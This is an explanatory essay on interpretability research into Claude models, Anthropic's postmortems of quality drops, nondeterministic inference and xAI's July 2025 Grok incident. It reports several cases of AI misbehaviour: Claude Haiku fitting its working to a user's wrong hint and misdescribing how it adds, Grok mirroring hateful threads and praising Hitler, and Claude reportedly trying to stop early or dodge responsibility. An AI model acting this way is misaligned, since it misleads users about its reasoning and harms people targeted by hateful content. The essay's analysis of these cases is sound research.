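Ameisen and colleagues then reversed the activity of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. The experiments are good evidence that Haiku uses two largely separate paths, but much weaker evidence for any exact rule that combines them.

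An earlier study by Nikankin and colleagues examined neurons instead of transcoder features and also found that language models add by combining rough rules. The two paths are therefore less likely to be a product of Anthropic's method.

### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in a chat and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, which is the method taught in school. The graph for its answer in the chat showed the same features as before.

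In addition with carrying, the tens digit cannot be worked out until the ones digits have been added. In Haiku, disrupting the last-digit path hardly changed the estimate of the sum's size, so that estimate did not depend on a carried 1. The graph is incomplete and could in principle miss a carrying step, but these experiments gave no evidence of one.

According to the researchers, the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which presumably describe carrying, but learned to add as training strengthened whatever internal steps led to the right number.

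The school account correctly describes a way to get 95, and it predicts Haiku's answer to every other sum that Haiku gets right. But it doesn't describe how Haiku got the answer. Someone who saw only the answers could not have discovered this, because both methods give the same ones. A self-report is another output of the model, with its own causes. It can suggest an explanation, but someone still has to test it.

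Sometimes outsiders can run that test. In another experiment, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, by 5. The user claimed to have got 4. Haiku's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed to fit it. On a problem that Haiku could do, the square root of 0.64, its final answer stayed correct whatever the user suggested. Anyone with access to the chatbot could vary a hint this way, although the researchers also used the graph to trace how the hint of 4 produced the 0.8.

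The best recent evidence suggests that self-reports draw on only part of what a model computes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic paper, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to make the model produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to separate a general tendency to produce the token from its use in one particular text. The few directions active at any moment accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activity.

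In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The model's answers about the language therefore depended on activity that its writing did not depend on.

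A test involving line length gave a similar result. Sonnet can continue a text and break its lines at about the right width. While it did so, no numbers appeared among the words its activity was ready to produce. When Sonnet was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and it answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties in its activity changed that answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks.

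Some self-reports may still be useful despite these results. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 became readable in that order before the answer, 49. If the model reported those intermediate results, it might well be right. But the report wouldn't show how it had added 4 to 17, and Haiku's account of carrying was wrong at that level of detail.

Gurnee and colleagues chose these directions for their effect on the model's words, so some of the link between the directions and reports was built in. The contrast between naming Spanish and writing it is more informative because the method did not guarantee it. The work also received some outside scrutiny before publication. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's report was still changing, partly in response to their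 questions, while they corresponded with Jack Lindsey.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. They say that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error nodes account for some of the rest. One prompt used scrambled spelling and capitals to disguise a request for password-stealing software. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

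The graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words, because it holds the attention shares fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". For GPT-2's choice between Mary and John, such a graph would miss the most interesting step, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where later heads attend. In the addition case, the graph doesn't show how information about 36 and 59 reaches the position where the answer appears.

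Letting features skip layers can also hide steps in the model's computation. On a prompt about capitals, an ordinary transcoder, whose features each imitate only one layer, showed a path through seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If the original model contains such a chain, the shorter graph misrepresents how that model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose real steps were known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output, and the penalty for using many features can encourage this. The evidence that this also happens in real language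 models is preliminary.

Changing Haiku itself, as in the addition experiments, partly guards against this. Ameisen and colleagues found that their repaired replacements predicted the effect of a change reasonably well one layer later, but much less well many layers later.

Other groups have begun to check the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes replications and extensions by researchers from EleutherAI, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire and other organisations, including Anthropic. Goodfire has also published a replication for a simple mechanism.

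### Why 95 rather than what?

The two-path explanation leaves out most of the graph, which itself captures only part of what Haiku did. Ameisen and colleagues measured part of this loss. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean the remaining nodes accounted for all the influence on the answer. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

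The features themselves also have no single natural level of detail. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders produced more specific features.

Philosophers disagree about whether leaving out detail makes an explanation worse. Carl Craver and David Kaplan (2020), in *Are More Details Better?*, argue that, other things being equal, an explanation improves as it includes more of the details relevant to the contrast it explains, but not with just any added detail. Michael Strevens (2008), in *Depth*, holds that details that make no difference weaken an explanation. His method starts with a causal account that implies the event, then removes details or makes them less precise as far as possible while the account still implies the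 event. An explanation of why a ball broke a window needs to say that the ball was heavy and fast enough, but not what it weighed to the gram.

Arnon Levy and William Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, add that leaving out details about a mechanism's parts can reveal how the mechanism is organised. Gene networks, for example, often contain a pattern in which one element affects another both directly and through a third. Biologists can study what this pattern does without describing every molecule. Lindsey and colleagues found the same pattern in Haiku, where the Texas features raised the score of "Austin" both directly and through features for saying "Austin".

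The sum shows how far these views really differ. What counts as relevant changes with the alternative:

| Why 95 rather than … | What makes the difference |
|---|---|
| 94 | the last-digit path, since both numbers are near 92 |
| 85 | the size path, since both numbers end in 5 |
| a word | features that mark the prompt as arithmetic and raise the scores of numbers |
| a refusal | whatever keeps the features for refusing to answer quiet |

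Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the third row "boring" because they do an obvious job and don't help choose the number, but they are boring only to someone who assumes the answer will be a number.

The refusal involves a different mechanism. In chats, Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. Haiku declined to say which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, it named a sport apparently at random. They ran this test on questions about people, so applying it to sums is an inference. If it does apply, Haiku would still give a number instead of refusing even if it added by carrying or got the sum wrong. Strevens would remove the two addition paths from this explanation because they make no difference to whether Haiku refuses. Craver and Kaplan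 would also say the paths don't improve the explanation, because they are irrelevant to the contrast between answering and refusing.

The views differ on whether detail below the level of the last-digit path improves an explanation of why Claude answered 95 rather than 94. Strevens would leave out the exact activity of the feature for 6 and 9, because it could have been somewhat higher or lower without changing the answer. Craver and Kaplan could count a description of how neurons produce that activity as an improvement, because a large enough change to those neurons would change the last digit.

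Some lower-level facts earn their place by answering a different question, such as why Haiku uses a memorised table at all instead of detecting the sum in one step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Let g(a) be what the first number contributes to that total and h(b) what the second contributes. Then

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

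If the threshold is zero and the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A feature for the sum therefore needs an intermediate step between it and the numbers, which the table entries provide. Nobody could work this out from a description of two paths alone.

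James Woodward (2021), in *Explanatory autonomy*, offers a test for when it is safe to leave detail out. Let C be the coarse description, F the finer detail and E the outcome. The detail is conditionally irrelevant if

P(E | do(C = c), do(F = f)) = P(E | do(C = c))

for every f that is compatible with c. Once someone has set the coarse factors, changing the fine ones has no further effect. This partly answers Franklin-Hall's complaint that interventionism gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations. It shows when a coarse account loses nothing, although it takes something like Strevens's view to make the detailed account worse.

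The published experiments show that the simplest account of how Haiku adds fails this test. In that account, Haiku picks the number nearest 92 that has the right last digit. After the intervention that changed the last digit to 8, it should therefore have answered 88, which is closer to 92 than 98 is, but it answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues say that other signals about size preserved the tens digit. An answer to "why 95 rather than 94?" can omit those signals, but an engineer needs to know about them to predict the effect of editing the last-digit path.

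### Testing a coarse description against the network

*Causal abstraction* turns the same idea into a formal test. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether a simple procedure and a network respond in the same way to matching interventions. Let N be the network, C the simple procedure, and τ a translation from the network's internal activity into the procedure's variables. For each input x, the test requires

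τ(Nᵢ(x)) = Cⱼ(x)

where i is a change to the network and j is the corresponding change to the procedure. In other words, changing the network and then translating should give the same result as making the matching change in the procedure.

A network that adds three numbers, *a* + *b* + *c*, might add *a* and *b* first, or *b* and *c* first. To find out which, an experimenter runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 but replaces the activity thought to hold the intermediate sum with the corresponding activity from a run on 4 + 5 + 1.

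| Procedure | Intermediate sum in 1 + 2 + 3 | Intermediate sum in 4 + 5 + 1 | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b) + c | 3 | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| a + (b + c) | 5 | 6 | 1 + 6 = 7 |

If one neuron holds *a* + *b*, transplanting its activity gives 12. This swap is repeated with many pairs of inputs, and the procedure's score is the share of swaps for which it predicts the network's answer. A coarse description that scores 100% includes everything needed to predict the answers in those swaps, no matter how much it omits about the neurons.

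The weak point is the translation, which can supply an addition that the network never performs. Suppose the network copies *a*, *b* and *c* into three neurons and adds all three at the end. A translation can treat the first two neurons together as the intermediate sum. Transplanting both gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as (a + b) + c predicts. Treating the last two neurons together as the sum gives 1 + 5 + 1 = 7, as a + (b + c) predicts. Both procedures pass, although the network never adds any two of the numbers before the third.

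In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove the far more general result that any network matches any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable and with no limit on the translation's complexity. They also tested language models with random weights, which could not do the name-choosing task that Wang and colleagues had set GPT-2. After training, powerful translations matched these models perfectly to an algorithm that can do the task. They conclude that causal abstraction explains nothing without further assumptions about how networks store information.

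Researchers can respond by allowing only simple translations, usually linear ones such as rotations. This keeps the translation from doing complicated work itself, but researchers then have to defend the assumption that networks store information linearly. In the example of the three copying neurons, two procedures remain possible even with a linear translation. Controls also help, such as the random maps and shuffled answers that Saha and colleagues used.

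Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that questions like these are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Correctly predicting new cases is stronger evidence for a translation than matching the cases used to find it.

By that standard, the account of Haiku's addition does fairly well. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effects of changing them, which limits how far they could fit the description to the results. However, they typically tried their changes over different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. The strongest support comes from a list of references that contains no written sum. Haiku had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Haiku gave 1995,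 and the feature for 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the year changed to 1998.

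## Claude's drops in quality and the software around the model

Anthropic's researchers made Haiku add wrongly by altering its internal activity. In August 2025, people who used Claude began to notice worse answers for a different reason. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes them to the software that runs the models on its servers. A second report, from April 2026, attributes a drop in quality to changes in the program people use to code with Claude. In both reports, Anthropic was explaining its own failure, largely from records that outsiders cannot see.

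### Three faults in one month

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can reach it through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Three faults overlapped:

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 to 18 September, depending on the platform |
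| unsuitable tokens got high probabilities | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| the most probable token sometimes vanished | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long texts, of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Anthropic does not report why these servers gave worse answers, or how much worse the answers were.

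Even a low rate of routing errors can affect many people. If each new conversation has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who starts 45 conversations has a 30% chance (1 − 0.992⁴⁵) of having at least one misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The software also tended to keep a conversation on the server where it had started, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

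The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration of the TPU servers. A feature meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

### How the software picks a token

To understand the third fault, one needs to know what happens after the network has finished. The network gives each token a logit, and the software turns the logits into probabilities:

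pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours the tokens with the highest logits. If only two tokens are possible, with logits 2 and 1, the first has a 73% probability at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

At higher temperatures, the software draws a token at random after discarding the least likely ones. *Top-p sampling* keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, which Anthropic typically sets at 0.99 or 0.999. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", the model gives "Paris" 0.90, "located" 0.06, "a" 0.03 and "known" 0.01. With a threshold of 0.99, the first three remain. If a fault then removes "Paris", the software will choose "located" two-thirds of the time and "a"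 the rest, so the answer will be wrong even though the network worked correctly.

Claude's models are too large for one TPU chip, so the probabilities of possible next tokens are spread across many chips, and sorting them takes time. To save time, Anthropic used a shortcut called *approximate top-k*, which quickly finds the most probable tokens and should make mistakes only among the least probable. But a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results. This happened for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together.

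An earlier workaround had hidden this fault. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added code to work around it. They later traced the problem to rounding. The models computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler carried out some steps in 32 bits, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. For example, the 16-bit format stores numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 in steps of about 0.002, so 0.4105 becomes 0.4102. If one step sets a cut-off at 0.4105 and another compares the rounded number with it, the top token falls below the cut-off and is dropped. In August 2025, the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it.

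Haiku 3.5 went wrong in late August rather than July because Anthropic had removed the workaround, and on TPUs rather than other chips because of the compiler. The engineers had good evidence for the compiler explanation, since a short piece of code that reproduced the fault on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors. Their evidence about the other models was weaker. User reports about Opus 3 were compatible with the fault, and the engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. They reversed the change for all three models anyway, and later switched to an exact method.

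### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic tests changes on benchmarks and releases them to small groups first, but benchmarks are poor at detecting rare failures. If a model usually gets 80% of a 500-question benchmark right, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.8 percentage points. A fault that makes 0.8% of requests fail completely lowers the score by only 0.6 points. Anthropic also reports that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a stray token did not necessarily make the final answer wrong.

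The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on things that should have been irrelevant, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Privacy rules generally kept engineers from reading conversations that had gone wrong unless users had submitted them as feedback. Complaints also didn't point to a single cause. Someone who got bad code from Sonnet 4 on 30 August might have been affected by the routing fault, the corrupted probabilities or possibly the missing token.

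Comparing models and platforms could have separated the three faults, but somebody first had to suspect that there were several. Only the missing token affected Haiku 3.5, and only the routing fault affected customers of the Amazon and Google platforms, though it reached at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and far fewer on Google's.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands, often over many turns. The models behind it write out reasoning before they act, and the software normally sends the earlier reasoning back to the model at each turn. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, names three changes that made the tool worse:

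| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| earlier reasoning deleted at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the effort setting on purpose. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Users could change the setting back, but most left it alone.

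The program was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. By mistake, it cleared old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less of a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the program from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some people hit their usage limits early.

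The fault passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It arose only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

The brevity instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests. On one of these tests, the instruction lowered the performance of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

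That is an ablation, which is a better kind of evidence than complaints. The evidence is still limited, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, the margin of error, or the number of tests that showed no drop, although it helps that two models lost the same amount. Anthropic adds that the instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the 3% measures the line's effect only alongside those changes.

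Before the report came out, many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened Claude to conserve it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that a spokesperson said the company does not degrade its models to cope with demand. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that users had complained about the number of tokens it consumed. Shorter reasoning reduces both waiting time and the use of computing power, so Anthropic could have lowered the default for either reason. Testing the product can show how the setting affected Claude's work, but finding out why Anthropic chose it would require evidence from inside the company.

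Anthropic's ClaudeDevs account on X wrote that "The models themselves didn't regress", as quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, also attributes the drops in quality to the *harness*, or scaffold, around the model. Anthropic's best evidence is its own finding that developers who used the same models directly, through its programming interface, were not affected.

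### An audit from outside

Users had meanwhile tried to explain the drops in quality themselves. Ben Vanik (2026) published *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an analysis of 6,852 session files from his work with Claude Code between 30 January and 1 April. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis from his logs. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, filed what appears to be the same analysis as a complaint. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she added that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

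This was behavioural analysis. The files recorded 234,760 uses of tools, so Vanik could count how often Claude read files before changing them.

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

These are large shifts in what Claude did, and they don't depend on anybody's impression of quality. Anthropic's report does not explain why Claude was already down to 2.8 reads per edit in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes.

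The analysis is much weaker on causes. It linked the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users, because the change spread in early March, just as complaints grew. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display. He pointed out that the logs on a user's computer no longer contained the reasoning, so Claude's analysis of them may have missed that the reasoning still took place.

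Vanik could partly make up for the missing text. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, and in 7,146 blocks where both were visible, signature length correlated with reasoning length at 0.971. From the signatures, he estimated that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, before the hiding began. Cherny did not dispute that fall, and named two changes that could have contributed. One was "adaptive thinking", which came with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model decide how long to reason. The other was the lower effort setting. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the drop in February.

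Vanik's own work also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. Different projects may need less reading per edit. His percentages imply that the first period contains only about 1,160 edits and the last about 14,900, and most of his January logs were missing. His most striking figure is that a script caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility 173 times after 8 March and never before. This is weak evidence, because he seems to have written the script only after the trouble began.

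To find the cause, he would have had to give Claude the same tasks twice, changing one setting between runs. Users could do this for effort and adaptive thinking, since Claude Code has a switch for each, but not for the deletion fault, which they did not know about.

The three causes in Anthropic's report don't explain some complaints well. Cherny read five transcripts from another user and confirmed that every request had used high effort. The turns where Claude invented facts, such as a list of software packages, contained no reasoning, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking, which the report does not list as a cause. The pattern is suggestive, but he had not yet reported whether Claude stopped inventing facts when the user switched adaptive thinking off.

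### The same prompt at temperature zero

Even when nothing is broken, the same weights can give different answers to the same text, including at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) tested this with an open model, Qwen3-235B. The lab sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

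The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 12.3 and seven copies of 0.04. Going from left to right, it gets 12.34, rounds to 12.3, and does the same six more times, so the total is 12.3. If it instead splits the work between two processor cores, one adds 12.3 and three of the small numbers and gets 12.3, while the other adds the remaining four and gets 0.16. The total is then 12.46, which rounds to 12.5. If this sum is one token's score and another token scores 12.4, the model chooses the other token only in the first case, and every later token is then based on a different text.

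The order of additions changes because servers process requests in batches. In a large batch, each core can do whole sums by itself, but in a small one some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their requests can change the wording of an answer even though none of their text leaks into it.

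Many engineers had blamed the variation on cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication a thousand times with identical results, and that running a language model normally requires no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. The lab tested its explanation by rewriting the arithmetic so that the order of operations no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The weights, prompt and temperature stayed the same, which makes this intervention as well controlled as any in the circuit research.

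Making outputs consistent slows the model down. In a test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the lab's improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes adding the method to the serving program SGLang, reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

### What model-level explanations leave out

Anthropic's researchers had traced how Haiku 3.5 does addition, and it is also the model that sometimes lost its most probable token. If somebody had asked it for 36 + 59 in late August 2025 and received 94, the two addition paths might still have worked perfectly and made 95 the most probable answer. The software might then have dropped 95, a fault that no attribution graph would have shown.

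*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines mechanistic interpretability as explaining the network in isolation, a restriction it calls *model-level*. A network combined with even the simplest rule for picking a token is a *system*, so it falls outside the definition.

The missing token was clearly outside the network. The deleted reasoning and the brevity instruction acted earlier, on the text the network received. An interpretability researcher could study how the network responds to a conversation without its earlier reasoning, but would have to take the deletion as given. The corrupted output is harder to classify because the fault changed the network's probabilities, but anyone who ran the same weights correctly in a laboratory would have seen normal ones.

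The paper accepts the limitation. It grants that models may think but says that "only systems behave", and it attributes the restriction to the history of the field, since a mechanistic account of a whole system is conceivable. The paper is less convincing on hardware. It describes networks as deterministic functions and experiments on them as perfectly reproducible, and it claims that researchers know essentially everything, formally, about how hardware carries out the computation. That is true of the function that the weights define, but real programs compute that function only approximately, which is why the compiler fault and the answers about Feynman arose.

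### When to cite the server

An explanation should include serving details when it addresses why the same weights gave different results on the same text for two users, on two days or on two cloud platforms, since the weights can't cause that difference. For example, an explanation of why Qwen wrote "New York City" in one run and "Queens" in another has to mention the batch. The batch is irrelevant to why Qwen wrote New York rather than Boston, because all 1,000 answers put Feynman's birth in New York.

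In such cases, investigators can apply Woodward's test of conditional irrelevance literally, by running the same prompt in batches of different sizes and on different chips. If the behaviour stays the same, the explanation should leave out the hardware. At temperature zero, if changes in serving can move any token's score by at most e, and the leading token is ahead by more than 2e, the choice of token cannot change. Similarly, the make of processor makes no difference to the refused loan, but it could change the outcome for an applicant whose score is within a rounding error of the limit.

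A difference too small to notice in one answer can still build up. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another uses them to update the weights, and the two may round numbers differently. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model in three ways. When the lab ignored the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the lab applied a statistical correction, and also when the two programs produced exactly the same numbers and no correction was used. The lab ran each version only once, but an engineer trying to explain the first run's failure would have had to look at the arithmetic.

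## Grok's July 2025 posts and the text a model is given

Instructions can do far more damage than the brevity line in Claude Code did. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Users of his social network X can get a reply from it by writing "@grok" in a post. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, sometimes unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI shut the bot off that afternoon. On the night of 11–12 July, it apologised and published an explanation.

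### Eleven old instructions

When somebody tags Grok, software assembles a text for the model to respond to. The text includes xAI's standing instructions, the post and earlier posts in the thread, and Grok can add to it by searching. xAI traced the failure to this software. According to its account, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" mistakenly added eleven outdated instructions to the text. xAI made the update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and it stayed active for 16 hours.

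Most of the eleven look harmless. They told Grok to answer in the language of the post, for example, to leave out links, and to promise users nothing. xAI blamed three "operative lines", which told Grok

- to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct";
- to understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in its response;
- to reply just like a human, be engaging, and not repeat what the post already contained.

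According to xAI, these lines sometimes made Grok ignore its core values to engage the user, and also made it go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of Grok's exchanges on X, includes a milder example of such mirroring. A user swore at Grok and asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok answered factually about heat and muscle proteins, in language as coarse as the user's.

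### What outsiders could check

xAI publishes prompts for Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders had an explanation before the company did. Shortly before 8 July, xAI had added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok's behaviour appeared to stem from this line, which xAI removed on 8 July. (Michigan Public dates the addition to the weekend, Fortune (2025) to Monday 7 July.)

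xAI's own account blamed different lines. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the one about offending people appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He adds that xAI updates the published files by hand. The public record therefore contained what xAI had chosen to publish, which was not the whole text that Grok received. That the eleven lines were there at all, how long they were active and what the experiments on them found all rest on xAI's word.

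The dates, which can be checked independently, only partly support xAI's account. The Forward reports that Grok had already made antisemitic claims about Hollywood studios on Sunday 6 July, more than a day before the faulty update. The update may explain why the posts got so much worse on Tuesday, but something else must have caused the earlier ones. One candidate is the published line about political incorrectness, if xAI added it early enough. Another is a larger edit to the prompt at about the same time. A user quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *No, Grok, No* says this edit removed lines that told Grok to be cautious about posts on X and search results.

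Screenshots of the posts are incomplete evidence too because, as Mowshowitz warns, a message to Grok can contain instructions that readers can't see. Grok's statements about itself are even weaker evidence. Engadget reports that after Grok came back, it told a user that old code had made it an "unwitting echo for extremist posts". But xAI had just posted the same explanation from the same account, so Grok may have been repeating it.

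### Removing lines one at a time

xAI says that it found the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In the simplest version of such a test, engineers collect threads that produced bad replies and run the model on them many times with all eleven lines in place. Then they delete one line, run the same threads again, and compare how often the replies are bad. If a line raises the rate of bad replies from 1% to 2%, for instance, engineers need about 2,300 replies to each version to tell the difference reliably from chance. xAI gives no rates or numbers of runs, and doesn't say whether it deleted lines singly or in groups.

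That last omission matters because lines can interact. Eleven lines make 2,048 combinations, and deleting one line at a time tests only twelve of them, including the full set. The table gives invented rates of bad replies for two lines, A and B, with the other nine held fixed.

| Lines present | If A and B need each other | If A and B can replace each other |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1% | 1% |
| only A | 2% | 18% |
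| only B | 3% | 19% |
| both | 20% | 20% |

In the middle column, deleting A lowers the rate by 17 points and deleting B lowers it by 18. These add up to 35, although the two lines together raised the rate by only 19. Nobody can say what share of the damage each line did, because nearly all of it came from the combination. In the right-hand column, deleting A lowers the rate by one point and deleting B by two, so a test of single lines would clear both of them, just as ablating one attention head at a time underrated GPT-2's backup heads. The size of the interaction is

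I = Y(A, B) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(neither)

where Y is the rate with the lines in brackets present. It is 20 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 16 points in the first case and 20 − 18 − 19 + 1 = −16 in the second. If two lines don't interact, it is zero.

Both patterns are plausible for Grok. A line about reflecting the tone of a post and a line about replying like a human might each be enough to make the model imitate a hostile thread. The line about giving offence might have little effect without another line instructing the model to match its surroundings. The eleven lines could also have interacted with the ordinary prompt, which contained the published line about political incorrectness until xAI removed it on the day of its investigation. Testing the eleven lines alone would not show whether the harm also depended on that line.

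How much each instruction contributed mattered little for the repair, because xAI deleted all eleven, which would have removed their effect in any case.

### "Independent of the underlying language model"

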